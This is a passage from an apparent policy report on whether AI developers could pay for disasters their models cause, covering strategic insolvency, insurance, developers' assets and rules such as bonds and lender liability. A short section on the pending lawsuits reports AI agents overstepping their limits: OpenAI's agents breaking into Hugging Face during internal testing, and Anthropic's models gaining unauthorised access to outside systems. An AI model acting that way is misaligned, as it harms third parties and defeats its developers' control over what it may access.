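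This subsidy is large when accidents are likely. Suppose a company with $90 million has an 80% chance of causing $100 million of harm, and a $40 million precaution would cut that chance to 50%. The precaution would prevent $30 million of expected harm, which is less than it costs. But the company would still buy it, because it would then have only $50 million left to lose, and its total expected loss, including the price of the precaution, would fall from $72 million to $65 million.

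The subsidy almost disappears for rare events. If the hypothetical developer bought the $0.1 billion safeguard, the chance of catastrophe would be 0.05%, so the subsidy would be worth $50,000. Trout adds that the subsidy applies only to care that makes accidents less likely, not to care that makes them less severe. Beard's result is therefore an exception to the judgment-proof problem, but it gives no reason to expect developers to take adequate care against catastrophes.

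### Gambling for survival

A company close to failure may take risks that a richer one would refuse. Suppose a struggling developer has $1 billion left after its debts. It can test its next model properly and earn $0.5 billion. Or it can rush the release, with a 50% chance of earning $4 billion and a 50% chance of earning nothing and causing $10 billion of harm.

Suppose a developer has $1 billion. If it tests its model, it ends up with $1.5 billion. If it rushes, it has an even chance of ending up with $5 billion or nothing, an average of $2.5 billion. It therefore rushes, even though rushing costs society $3 billion on average. A developer with $50 billion would test, because it would have to pay for the harm in full. It would have $50.5 billion if it tested and an average of $47 billion if it rushed.

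How much care a firm takes also depends on what is most likely to make it fail. Trout describes a model by the economists Evans and Gilpatric in which a firm can fail because of low profits or a large liability. If liability is the main threat, the firm may take more care than a fully solvent one would, because failure would also cost its owners their future profits. If low profits are the main threat, spending on safety makes failure more likely, and the firm takes even less care than the basic judgment-proof model predicts.

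Trout cites studies in which companies with low operating margins had less safe products or more injured workers. That fits the model, but such companies may simply have had no money for safety. In *Growing Out of Trouble?*, however, Gormley and Matsa (2010) found that companies facing the risk of large new liabilities tended to spread their risk, rather than gamble, by buying large, unrelated businesses.

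### Moving assets out of reach

A company can also deliberately make itself judgment-proof by arranging its assets or structure so that people with large claims cannot collect. This is called strategic insolvency. *The Death of Liability* (LoPucki, 1996) describes several legal ways to do it.

The simplest is to put risky work in a subsidiary with few assets, because a parent company does not normally owe its subsidiary's debts. The table shows what happens if the developer runs its AI systems through such a subsidiary. The last two columns show what it saves by buying the $20 million safeguard against the ordinary incident and the $100 million safeguard against the catastrophe. All columns except the first are in millions of dollars a year.

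| Assets victims can reach | Developer's share of the $600 million expected harm | Saving from the $20 million safeguard | Saving from the $100 million safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | 600 | 40 | 250 |
| $50 billion | 150 | 40 | 25 |
| $1 billion | 101 | 40 | 0.5 |
| $0.2 billion | 20.2 | 8 | 0.1 |

A developer with $1 billion in the subsidiary still has good reason to prevent ordinary incidents, but it loses even that reason if the subsidiary holds only $0.2 billion. Strategic insolvency can therefore make the developer less careful to prevent accidents that the whole group could easily pay for.

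A company can also pledge its assets to lenders, who then have first claim on those assets, ahead of accident victims. If the developer borrowed $30 billion against its data centres and paid the money to shareholders, only $20 billion would be left for victims. Renting has a similar effect, since victims can't seize data centres that belong to someone else. LoPucki reports that by 1976 only 20% of US bankruptcy liquidations paid anything to unsecured creditors, and by 1991–92 only 5% did. He attributes the decline to laws that made it easier to pledge assets.

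A company can combine these methods. In one of LoPucki's examples, a manufacturer sells its customers' unpaid bills to a subsidiary, which borrows from a bank to buy them. The manufacturer then passes the cash to its own shareholders. If its products later injure people, they can take the manufacturer's shares in the subsidiary, but the subsidiary has to repay the bank before it pays anything to whoever holds those shares.

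A newer method is the "Texas two-step," in which a company uses Texas law to split in two and assign its assets to one part and its debts to the other. The part with the debts then files for bankruptcy, which normally halts lawsuits against it while the court works out a settlement.

### How courts have responded

US courts can make a parent company or shareholder pay a subsidiary's debts ("piercing the corporate veil"), but they rarely do so merely because the subsidiary has little money. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a taxi hit a pedestrian. The owner had divided his cabs among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. New York's highest court ruled that this alone did not make him personally liable.

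Courts have been tougher on companies that move assets away from existing claims. Kerr-McGee separated its valuable oil and gas business from decades of pollution liabilities, which it left with Tronox, a company that went bankrupt in 2009. In 2013 a judge found that Kerr-McGee had acted to hinder creditors, and its new owner, Anadarko, settled for $5.15 billion. This remedy is less useful against a company that shields its assets years before an accident, when there are no victims yet.

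Johnson & Johnson tried the Texas two-step in 2021 in response to tens of thousands of claims that its talc products had caused cancer. A federal appeals court dismissed the bankruptcy in 2023 because the new company wasn't in financial distress, since its parent had promised to fund it up to a limit of at least $61.5 billion. Judges rejected two further attempts, in 2023 and 2025. But courts in North Carolina allowed a similar bankruptcy over Georgia-Pacific's asbestos claims to continue for years. Under the appeals court's reasoning, a parent can also improve the new company's chances of staying in bankruptcy by promising it less money, because the company then looks more distressed.

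Courts can also stop bankruptcy from cancelling certain duties. A 2008 ruling against Apex Oil did this for some pollution clean-up orders, which gave lenders a reason to worry about their borrowers' emissions. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) found that loans then became more expensive for companies that were close to bankruptcy and released the relevant chemicals, and that those companies also polluted less.

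### Evidence that companies use the shield

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied hazards that make workers ill many years after exposure. By then, a small firm that did the dangerous work may have closed. Ringleb and Wiggins compared the entry of small firms across US industries between 1967 and 1980, as liability became stricter. More small firms entered the hazardous industries, which they took as a sign that large companies were handing dangerous tasks to them to avoid paying damages.

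Counting new firms can't show who gave them the work or whether the work became more dangerous. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* offers a partial check by comparing US states with different liability laws for polluters. Strict liability made toxic releases less frequent and less severe. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but their number did not necessarily grow. Strict liability can therefore reduce overall harm even if some companies escape it.

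The strongest evidence comes from a 1998 Supreme Court decision, *United States v. Bestfoods*. Federal law makes the owners and operators of toxic sites pay to clean them up. If a subsidiary couldn't pay, courts in some regions had held its parent liable merely because the parent controlled the subsidiary or had the power to. The Supreme Court ruled that a parent is liable only if it ran the polluting plant itself or if there are grounds to pierce the corporate veil. The ruling changed little in other regions, where courts already used a narrow test.

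Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this difference to study plants belonging to 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003. They compared plants in regions where the law changed with plants in regions where it did not, looking at plants with the same parent and plants using the same chemicals. Where parents gained protection, toxic ground pollution rose by 5% to 9% relative to other plants over the next five years. For plants with publicly traded parents, the increase was about 17%. Plants without a parent company showed no increase, which suggests that the ruling, rather than some other regional trend, caused the rise in pollution.

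Plants polluted more because they took less care. They cut back on pollution-reducing changes to equipment and production processes by 15% to 17%, while their output and employment hardly changed. Akey and Appel explain that clean-up costs are often fixed, so these costs have little effect on how much a plant produces. As the theory predicts, the increase in pollution was concentrated in weaker subsidiaries and in plants whose parents were near financial distress or already had environmental liabilities.

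The Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries* reports that adding one layer to a company's structure was associated with 39% more toxic emissions, a much larger figure. But companies with dirtier plants may have more reason to add layers, so Akey and Appel's comparison is more reliable. Its main weakness as a guide to AI is that it measures routine waste disposal, not rare disasters.

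### What restrains solvent companies

A company that goes bankrupt loses its future profits as well as its assets. Suppose the hypothetical developer's future profits are worth another $200 billion to its owners, and a catastrophe would end the business. A catastrophe would then cost the owners $250 billion. Halving its probability would save them an expected $0.125 billion a year, so they would now buy the $0.1 billion safeguard.

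This argument is persuasive for a profitable developer, but incomplete. The owners still gain nothing from the shutdown system that cuts the harm from $500 billion to $100 billion, because either amount would bankrupt the company. They may also expect to keep the business after bankruptcy. LoPucki cites an earlier study in which owner-managers kept control of 75% of the companies that survived bankruptcy reorganisation.

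Managers have their own reasons for caution, since they can lose their jobs and reputations if the company fails. Gormley and Matsa suggest that managers bought the unrelated businesses to protect themselves. But the way managers are paid can make them less cautious. Akey and Appel found that pollution rose mainly at companies whose executives gained more from swings in the share price. An AI developer that pays its leaders largely in stock options could have the same problem.

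Legal scholars disagree about how often large companies protect themselves through strategic insolvency. LoPucki accepted that cost, public relations and social norms had held the largest companies back, but he expected cheaper computer record-keeping to erode these restraints. White challenged this prediction in *Corporate judgment proofing*, arguing that the data show no growing use of these techniques, according to Steven Schwarcz's *The Inherent Irrationality of Judgment Proofing*. More than two decades after LoPucki and White's exchange, Johnson & Johnson, a rich company with a reputation to protect, tried the Texas two-step three times.

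Reputation also deters harm only if people are likely to find out about it. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales used internal documents to study pollution by DuPont, a respected and solvent chemical company. The pollution eventually cost DuPont around $1 billion. Shapira and Zingales conclude that polluting was still a rational choice for the company given the chance of detection, even if preventing it would have cost less than the damage to people's health.

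## How much would the leading AI developers pay for a disaster today?

A leading AI developer could pay for a disaster that cost a few billion dollars, but none could pay in full for one that cost $500 billion. By rough estimates, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta each have net assets of between $200 billion and just over $400 billion, Anthropic has more than $100 billion, and OpenAI has around $50 billion. Insurance would add little. Victims would also have to win in court first, and US courts have not yet settled many of the legal questions their cases would raise.

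### What US victims would have to prove

In the United States, state law governs most claims for accidental harm. A victim who sues for negligence has to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm.

Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, harming patients. To hold the developer liable, the patients would have to show that the attack would have failed, or done less damage, without the model. They would also have to show that the developer should have foreseen the attack, because courts often find that someone else's deliberate crime breaks the link between a defendant's carelessness and the harm.

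Developers' own warnings could help victims on this point. Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus for its public share sale lists "malware creation, phishing, and infrastructure attacks" among the possible misuses of its models, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). The company also estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue this year came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies, as Nolan reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026).

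Some victims could lose in court even with strong evidence. In negligence cases, US courts generally don't let people recover purely financial losses from a company they had no prior relationship with. A shop that lost a week's sales because an AI-assisted attack took its payment provider offline would probably get nothing from the developer. Much of the harm from a large cyberattack could be of this kind, and liability would give the developer no reason to take it into account.

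Victims can also sue over a defective product. A product is defective if it differs from its intended design, has an unsafe design, or comes without adequate warnings. Liability for the first kind is strict. But many states accept a claim of unsafe design only if the victim shows that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger, which brings the test close to negligence. For a language model, the victim might have to identify a training method or filter that would have prevented the harm without making the model much less useful, and few outsiders know enough about a model to do that.

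A court would first have to decide whether AI software counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, but not where they concerned the ideas in its messages. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

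### What the pending lawsuits could decide

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida's suit in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". It also faces more than a dozen private lawsuits over alleged harms.

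These cases could show how far a developer has to protect vulnerable users, and whether a conversation with a chatbot can count as the legal cause of a suicide. They may show less about what a developer would owe after a disaster. State consumer-protection laws usually let an attorney general seek a penalty for each misleading act, and the penalty doesn't grow with the harm. A developer facing only these penalties would have a reason to make accurate safety claims, but its marginal stake in the harm could be close to zero.

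California's case is closer to the accidents that worry safety researchers. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). OpenAI's agents carried out the attack during the company's own test, so OpenAI can't blame a customer or a criminal for misusing its product. The court may have to decide how well a developer must contain an unreleased model, and whether OpenAI could have foreseen an attack it never asked for.

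The answer also matters to other developers. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security testing. A ruling against OpenAI would make such incidents more expensive for every developer, while a ruling in its favour could leave outside parties bearing much of the risk from internal testing.

### How contracts move the loss

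Developers' contracts also affect who pays. Anthropic indemnifies business customers against third parties' intellectual-property claims over its service and outputs, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. The indemnity does not apply if the customer has changed the outputs, combined them with other material or used them in a way that violates someone else's rights. Business customers indemnify Anthropic in return (ConductAtlas, *Customer Indemnification of Anthropic*), and users of its chatbot agree to cover any claims arising from their breach of its terms (ConductAtlas, *User Indemnification of Anthropic Parties*).

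An indemnity is worth only as much as whoever gives it can pay. If a chatbot user breached the terms and caused $1 billion of harm, Anthropic could recover almost nothing from them. A large business customer could pay much more. Anthropic's promises to its customers could also be expensive because, according to Sellers, its prospectus discloses indemnities with no upper limit.

Software suppliers commonly cap their liability to a customer at about a year's fees. Under such a cap, a customer that pays $1 million a year and loses $50 million to a faulty AI agent would recover only $1 million from the supplier. Third parties harmed by the agent never agreed to the cap, so it doesn't bind them.

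### The new European rules

It will soon be easier for victims in the European Union to claim compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless.

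The directive also helps victims who can't examine how a complex system works. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the developer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may only need to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The previous directive let countries cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical items, at no less than €70 million. The new one has no such cap, and companies can't use contracts to avoid liability under it.

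However, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data that they don't use for work. A company that loses money in an AI-driven cyberattack would have to rely on other laws. Developers also keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence. It could matter a lot for AI, because a model may behave dangerously in ways that no existing test would have revealed.

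### How much insurers would pay

In 2025, OpenAI had insurance cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, arranged with help from the broker Aon. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025), which summarises a Financial Times report, notes that sources disagreed about the amount. Even $300 million would cover less than a third of the hypothetical developer's ordinary $1 billion incident. OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits.

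Anthropic has already had to use its own funds for part of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which shows that a frontier developer can pay a bill of this size even when insurers don't cover all of it. The whole settlement was about 5% of the $32 billion Anthropic had raised from investors by then. The case is an imperfect guide to accidents, because Anthropic chose to copy the authors' books.

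Neither developer has enough insurance to pass on much of a billion-dollar loss, so moral hazard from insurance is a small problem for now. It could grow if insurers sold the developers much larger policies.

Insurers have been excluding AI damage from the policies of many businesses that use AI, mostly with the approval of US state regulators. Verisk, whose standard wording many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A business without cover has more reason to sue the developer for its losses, so these exclusions could leave developers more exposed unless their contracts limit what customers can claim.

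Nolan reports that the warning about insurers' capacity in Anthropic's prospectus applies to any single insurer and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate". Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", according to *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that the company also doubts whether insurers have the expertise.

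Companies list remote dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, so the warning about catastrophe in Anthropic's filing is not an estimate of how likely one is. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays the danger down to make Anthropic sound like a normal company (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

### What the companies own and owe

The developer has to pay anything that insurers don't. The table compares six companies, in billions of dollars. The figures for the first four come from their annual reports for fiscal 2025, which ended in June for Microsoft. Net assets are what a company owns minus what it owes.

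| Company | Revenue | Profit or loss | Debts and other liabilities | Assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 403 | 132 profit | 180 | 415 net |
| Amazon | 717 | 78 profit | 407 | 411 net |
| Microsoft | 282 | 102 profit | 275 | 343 net |
| Meta | 201 | 60 profit | 149 | 217 net |
| Anthropic (first half of 2026) | 16 | 0.7 operating loss | 441 in computing contracts it can't cancel | 122 in cash and short-term investments |
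| OpenAI (2025) | 13 | 21 operating loss | Not public | 50 before debts |

The four large companies have since spent heavily on data centres, so their figures indicate only rough scale. Victims might also collect less than the last column suggests. About a third of Microsoft's net assets is goodwill, which creditors can't sell separately. Goodwill is the amount Microsoft paid for other companies above the value of their identifiable assets.

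Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of it was a non-cash accounting charge for the rising value of notes that convert into shares. Its operations generated $3.9 billion in cash. OpenAI's losses are more serious for anyone hoping to collect from it. In the third quarter, OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, while Anthropic lost $567 million before adjustments on revenue of nearly $17 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). The two companies count some sales differently, but that can't explain such a large gap in losses.

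OpenAI held just over $50 billion in assets at the end of 2025, about half of it in cash, according to Quartz (2026). By coincidence, creditors of the invented developer could reach the same amount. OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion that year, more than OpenAI's own revenue. It has raised more money since, but its adjusted operating losses for the second and third quarters of 2026 totaled $21 billion.

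Anthropic has far more cash but has promised to spend far more than it has. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) counts $630 billion in contracts for computing power, 70% of which Anthropic can't cancel. Mowshowitz puts the total nearer $800 billion and Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion.

In a bankruptcy, those suppliers could compete with victims. Suppose Anthropic had only its $122 billion and owed victims $500 billion. With no other creditors, the victims would collect the full $122 billion. If suppliers also claimed the full $441 billion, each creditor would receive about 13 cents on the dollar, and victims would get about $65 billion in total. Suppliers would probably claim less than that, because they could rent the computers to someone else. Even so, a developer's contracts can sharply reduce what victims receive without changing how much cash it holds.

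### Why market value would not pay the victims

Investors value these companies at much more than their net assets. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each in November 2026, which valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). That is about three times the cost of the $500 billion catastrophe, but it doesn't establish that Anthropic could pay for one.

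A company's market value is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. Investors own the shares, and the price reflects the profits they expect in future. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share price rose to almost $115 on its first day of trading, then fell to around $95 by the afternoon. That fall cut the company's market value by roughly $360 billion within hours without changing its bank balance.

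Only the money a company raises by selling new shares adds to what victims can collect. The sale brought in $81.3 billion, but part of that went to existing shareholders selling their own shares. The company receives nothing from those sales, as Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains.

A company could try to raise more money after a disaster by selling shares or borrowing against future profits. But the disaster would reduce the profits that investors expect, which would make raising money harder. The California utility PG&E filed for bankruptcy in 2019 while facing an estimated $30 billion in wildfire claims. It settled with fire victims for $13.5 billion, half of it in PG&E shares.

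Some companies can pay more than their net assets if they keep earning. BP was able to pay more than $60 billion over many years for its 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico because it could go on selling oil. Alphabet could go on selling advertising after an AI disaster. Anthropic and OpenAI, however, depend almost entirely on their models, which customers might abandon and governments might shut down. Their market value is therefore least likely to be available to compensate victims after a disaster so large that their other assets can't cover the damages.

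### Would a $20 billion loss bankrupt a developer?

Trout argued in 2025 that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion, and that a loss of this size would not bankrupt the largest firms. He is right about the four large technology companies. The loss would take about 5% of the net assets of Alphabet or Amazon, 6% of Microsoft's and 9% of Meta's. Each company could pay it with less than half a year's profit at its 2025 rate.

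Anthropic has joined this group since Trout wrote. By October 2025 it had raised $32 billion in total, so a $20 billion loss could have ruined it. By October 2026 it had raised $141 billion and spent little of it, so the same loss would take about 16% of its cash and short-term investments.

OpenAI is the developer whose ability to pay is in doubt. At the end of 2025, a $20 billion loss would have taken 40% of its assets and most of its cash. It survived an operating loss of $20.9 billion that year, but only because investors expected large profits later and kept supplying money. They might stop after a disaster.

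If $20 billion is the most that insurers can provide, insurance would cover only losses that the richest developers could already pay without it. Insurers could still help by checking these developers' safeguards, but the insurance wouldn't cover losses beyond the developers' assets. For a start-up with $100 million, the same policy would greatly increase what victims could collect.

The table shows roughly the most each company could pay in damages if victims could collect from all the assets in its corporate group and the company earned nothing more. The last column shows how much the $100 million safeguard from the earlier example, which halves a 0.1% yearly chance of a $500 billion catastrophe, would reduce the company's expected yearly damages under strict liability.

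| Company | Stops paying at about | Yearly saving from the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet or Amazon | $410 billion | $205 million |
| Microsoft | $340 billion | $170 million |
| Meta | $220 billion | $110 million |
| Anthropic | $120 billion | $60 million |
| OpenAI | $50 billion | $25 million |

The four large companies would buy the safeguard to avoid damages, though Meta only barely, while Anthropic and OpenAI would not. By the table's estimates, a disaster as expensive as Hurricane Katrina, which cost about $125 billion, would take everything Anthropic could pay and more than twice what OpenAI could pay. The other four could pay for it.

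Market value affects owners' incentives even though victims can't collect it. If a catastrophe would wipe out Anthropic's $1.5 trillion market value, halving the catastrophe's probability is worth about $750 million a year to shareholders, many times the cost of the safeguard. But like the invented developer's owners, they would gain nothing from making a disaster less severe if it would still ruin the company.

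## Which rules can make a developer answer for more than its own assets?

Lawmakers can require a developer to hold more assets or buy insurance. They can also make others, such as its lenders, parent company, shareholders, executives or rivals, pay what the developer can't. The best evidence comes from Texas oil drillers, who left less pollution once they had to post bonds, and from US banks, which failed less often when shareholders had to help pay their debts. Both cases involved far smaller losses than a $500 billion AI catastrophe would.

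### Minimum assets or compulsory insurance?

A minimum asset rule bars a company from a dangerous activity unless it has at least a set amount of assets. Under compulsory insurance, a company with too few assets can buy cover to make up the difference. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem* (Shavell, 2005) compares the two rules.

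A minimum asset requirement excludes parties with the least to lose, who would take the least care, but it also excludes some whose activity would be worth more than the harm it risks. In Shavell's model, the best minimum is always below the possible harm, because a party that can almost pay in full already takes nearly the right amount of care, so excluding it achieves little.

Insurance works better if the insurer can see how careful the buyer is. Suppose someone with $100,000 in assets has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, they expect to pay $1,000, and cutting the chance by a tenth of a percentage point saves them $100. If they have to buy $500,000 of cover, the fair premium is $5,000, and an insurer that sees the same improvement would cut it by $500.

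If the insurer can't observe how much care a policyholder takes, paying the premium can lead the policyholder to take less. Someone with $200,000 who might owe $1 million would lose everything in an accident, with or without $500,000 of cover. After paying a $30,000 premium, they have only $170,000 left to lose, so they take less care. Shavell gives an example in which a minimum-asset rule is better for this reason. It keeps out people who are poor and careless, while an insurance requirement strict enough to do the same would also make richer, more careful people pay premiums, which would lead them to stop taking precautions.

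The hypothetical developer has $50 billion, so it would need $450 billion of insurance to cover the catastrophe in full. If the insurer could see the $100 million safeguard that halves the yearly chance of catastrophe, buying it would cut the premium by $225 million a year and the developer's own expected loss by $25 million, so the developer would buy it. If the insurer couldn't see the safeguard, the developer would save only the $25 million. And if insurers can supply only about $20 billion of cover, as Trout estimates, the total saving would be just $35 million a year even with perfect pricing. Catastrophe bonds might raise more money, but the gap is about $430 billion.

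A minimum-asset rule could shut out some developers. This safeguard is worth buying for a strictly liable developer only if it has more than $200 billion in assets. On rough figures for 2025 and 2026, a minimum at that level would admit Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, but exclude Anthropic and OpenAI unless they raised more capital.

Trout favours requiring a few major developers to insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. The requirement would encourage them to form one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual. He would bar developers from relying only on a captive insurer, since the same corporate group would still pay. Compulsory cover would work only if courts held developers liable.

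### When care limits the size of the harm

Shavell's model covers care that makes accidents less likely, while Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals When Harm Is Endogenous*, studied care that reduces the harm an accident causes. If care costs *x*, the chance of an accident is *p* and the harm remaining after care is *h*, a party takes care only if its assets are at least *h* + *x*/*p*, and takes none below that level.

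If the emergency shutdown system that cuts a catastrophe's damage from $500 billion to $100 billion costs $40 million a year, and the yearly chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, the threshold is $140 billion in assets. A developer with $130 billion expects to lose $130 million a year without the system and $140 million with it ($100 million in damages plus the $40 million cost), so it doesn't buy it. A developer with $150 billion does, because it expects to lose $150 million a year without the system.

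Raising a developer's assets from $50 billion to $130 billion would therefore not increase this kind of care. Kim and Koh conclude that regulators may do best to exclude everyone below the threshold, even though that threshold is higher than the harm a careful party would cause. Shavell's model never supports a rule this strict.

Insurance can also take a developer over the threshold. Suppose the hypothetical developer must show $150 billion in assets and insurance cover combined, so it buys $100 billion of cover. With the shutdown system, the insurer pays for the whole disaster. Without it, the insurer pays $100 billion and the victims also take the developer's own $50 billion. The system therefore saves the developer an average of $50 million a year, which is more than it costs. The insurer doesn't need to check whether the developer has the system, because it pays $100 billion either way.

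However, a developer with the system would then pay nothing after a catastrophe, so it would have no reason to prevent one unless the premium rewarded prevention. A regulator would have to know which kind of care matters more before setting the requirement, and nobody knows this yet for AI.

### What happened when Texas required bonds

Oil and gas companies are supposed to plug their wells when production ends. Some go bankrupt first and leave "orphan" wells, which can contaminate groundwater. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every producer to provide financial security, usually a bond of $25,000 to $250,000 depending on how many wells it had.

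With a surety bond, another company (the surety) promises to pay if the driller doesn't. *Testimony of Douglas R. Emerick* (2025), given for the oil industry in New Mexico, explains that the surety then seeks repayment from the driller. Sureties aim to lose nothing and may demand collateral in advance. A bond creates less moral hazard than insurance because the driller still owes the whole cost. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that the price of a bond also depended on the driller's finances and safety record.

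Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the rule's effect by comparing the output of bonded companies with that of companies that did not yet have to comply. This comparison was possible because, from March 2002, each company had to comply when its annual licence came up for renewal, and the state regulator had assigned the renewal months, so companies couldn't choose their date.

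The table, from Boomhower's *Online Appendix*, shows the share of producers that left the industry in each year, counted from March to February.

| Size of company | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

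Boomhower estimates that the rule raised the exit rate by about 5 to 7 percentage points, with hardly any effect on the largest companies. Among the smaller 80% of companies, production fell by about 5% when the requirement took effect for them. The smallest three-fifths of companies transferred 15.6% of their leases to other operators that year, up from 9% in neighbouring years. For their best leases, the share rose to 12.8% from 3.9%. Most of the production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped, and Boomhower thinks that production may have been doing more harm than good.

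Pollution fell much more than production. Departing companies had been leaving about 16 orphan wells a month, and afterwards they left about three. The number of orphan wells per lease fell by 65%, and violations of water-protection rules fell by about a quarter. Boomhower estimates that an orphan well causes roughly $120,000 in damage, mostly from the risk to groundwater, but warns that this figure depends on strong assumptions.

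Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, are the closest match to an AI accident because they are sudden and rare. They fell by 69%, or by 51% when Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison. This is the weakest of the results because he couldn't reliably match blowouts to companies and had to rely on statewide totals before and after the law.

Pollution fell partly because bad operators left. Their exit does little economic harm in an industry with thousands of small producers, where other companies can take over their wells. If a bonding rule drove out one of the few frontier developers, customers would have one fewer large developer to choose from.

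Texas shows what bonds can achieve when they are new, but governments elsewhere have let them shrink relative to cleanup costs. Taxpayers for Common Sense (2025), a US budget watchdog, reports that federal minimum bond amounts stayed the same for more than 60 years. By 2019 the average federal bond was $2,122 per well, while cleaning up a well was estimated to cost $71,000. *Managing Environmental Liability* finds that bonds are too small to cover plugging costs in 11 of the 13 states it examines. Legislators could avoid this by tying the bond required of an AI developer to a measure that grows with the risk.

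Companies can also shed their obligations by selling the assets that carry them. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that low-revenue wells tend to pass to low-revenue companies. The NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), a summary of their research, reports that transferred idle wells were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged after five years than wells that had not changed hands. Smaller companies may run old wells more cheaply, but the sale also lets a rich company pass the clean-up to one that may go bankrupt. In an interview for Resources' *How Do Oil Wells Become Orphans?*, Armitage recommends requiring adequate bonds from the start of a well's life. For AI, that would mean requiring them before a developer trains or releases a model.

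### Lenders and parent companies

A lender that has to pay the damages its borrower can't has a reason to check the borrower's safety. If the lender can see how careful the borrower is, it can make care a condition of the loan. But the economist Rohan Pitchford showed in 1995 that lender liability can make borrowers less careful when lenders can't observe their care. The lender charges more to cover the expected damages, which leaves the borrower with less to lose in an accident.

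Suppose the owners of a start-up will keep $2 billion after repaying their loan if there is no accident, and nothing if there is one. A $45 million precaution that cuts the chance of an accident from 5% to 2.5% saves them $50 million on average, so they take it. Now suppose the lender must pay victims $10 billion after an accident. Even if it expects the owners to take the precaution, it has to charge about $260 million more. That reduces the owners' stake to $1.74 billion. The precaution now saves them less than $44 million, so they drop it, and the lender has to charge still more.

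As Shavell summarises the model, the benefit of lender liability is that lenders make owners put more of their own money into the company. Partial liability is usually best because it keeps some of that benefit while lenders charge less than they would under full liability. But a regulator could require the extra capital directly, and Pitchford found that the best such requirement did as well as the best lender liability rule.

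US experience with toxic waste suggests that making lenders liable can also give them a reason to watch borrowers less closely. In 1990 a federal appeals court indicated that a lender could be liable if it was involved enough in a borrower's finances to influence how the borrower handled waste. Congress narrowed the rule in 1996. For AI, a similar rule could apply to the cloud companies that finance developers and supply their computing power. These companies are rich and can observe some of what a developer does, but they might respond by moving these deals into subsidiaries with fewer assets.

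Parent liability is simpler because a parent can usually control its subsidiary. The strongest evidence for it is Akey and Appel's finding that plants polluted more after the Supreme Court gave their parents more protection. If the invented developer had put its AI systems in a subsidiary with $0.2 billion, the $20 million safeguard against ordinary incidents would save it only $8 million a year, too little to justify buying the safeguard. Making the parent liable would raise that saving to $40 million, and the developer would buy the safeguard again. But the rule adds nothing for harm beyond what the whole group owns, and a parent can still sell the risky business.

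### Shareholders

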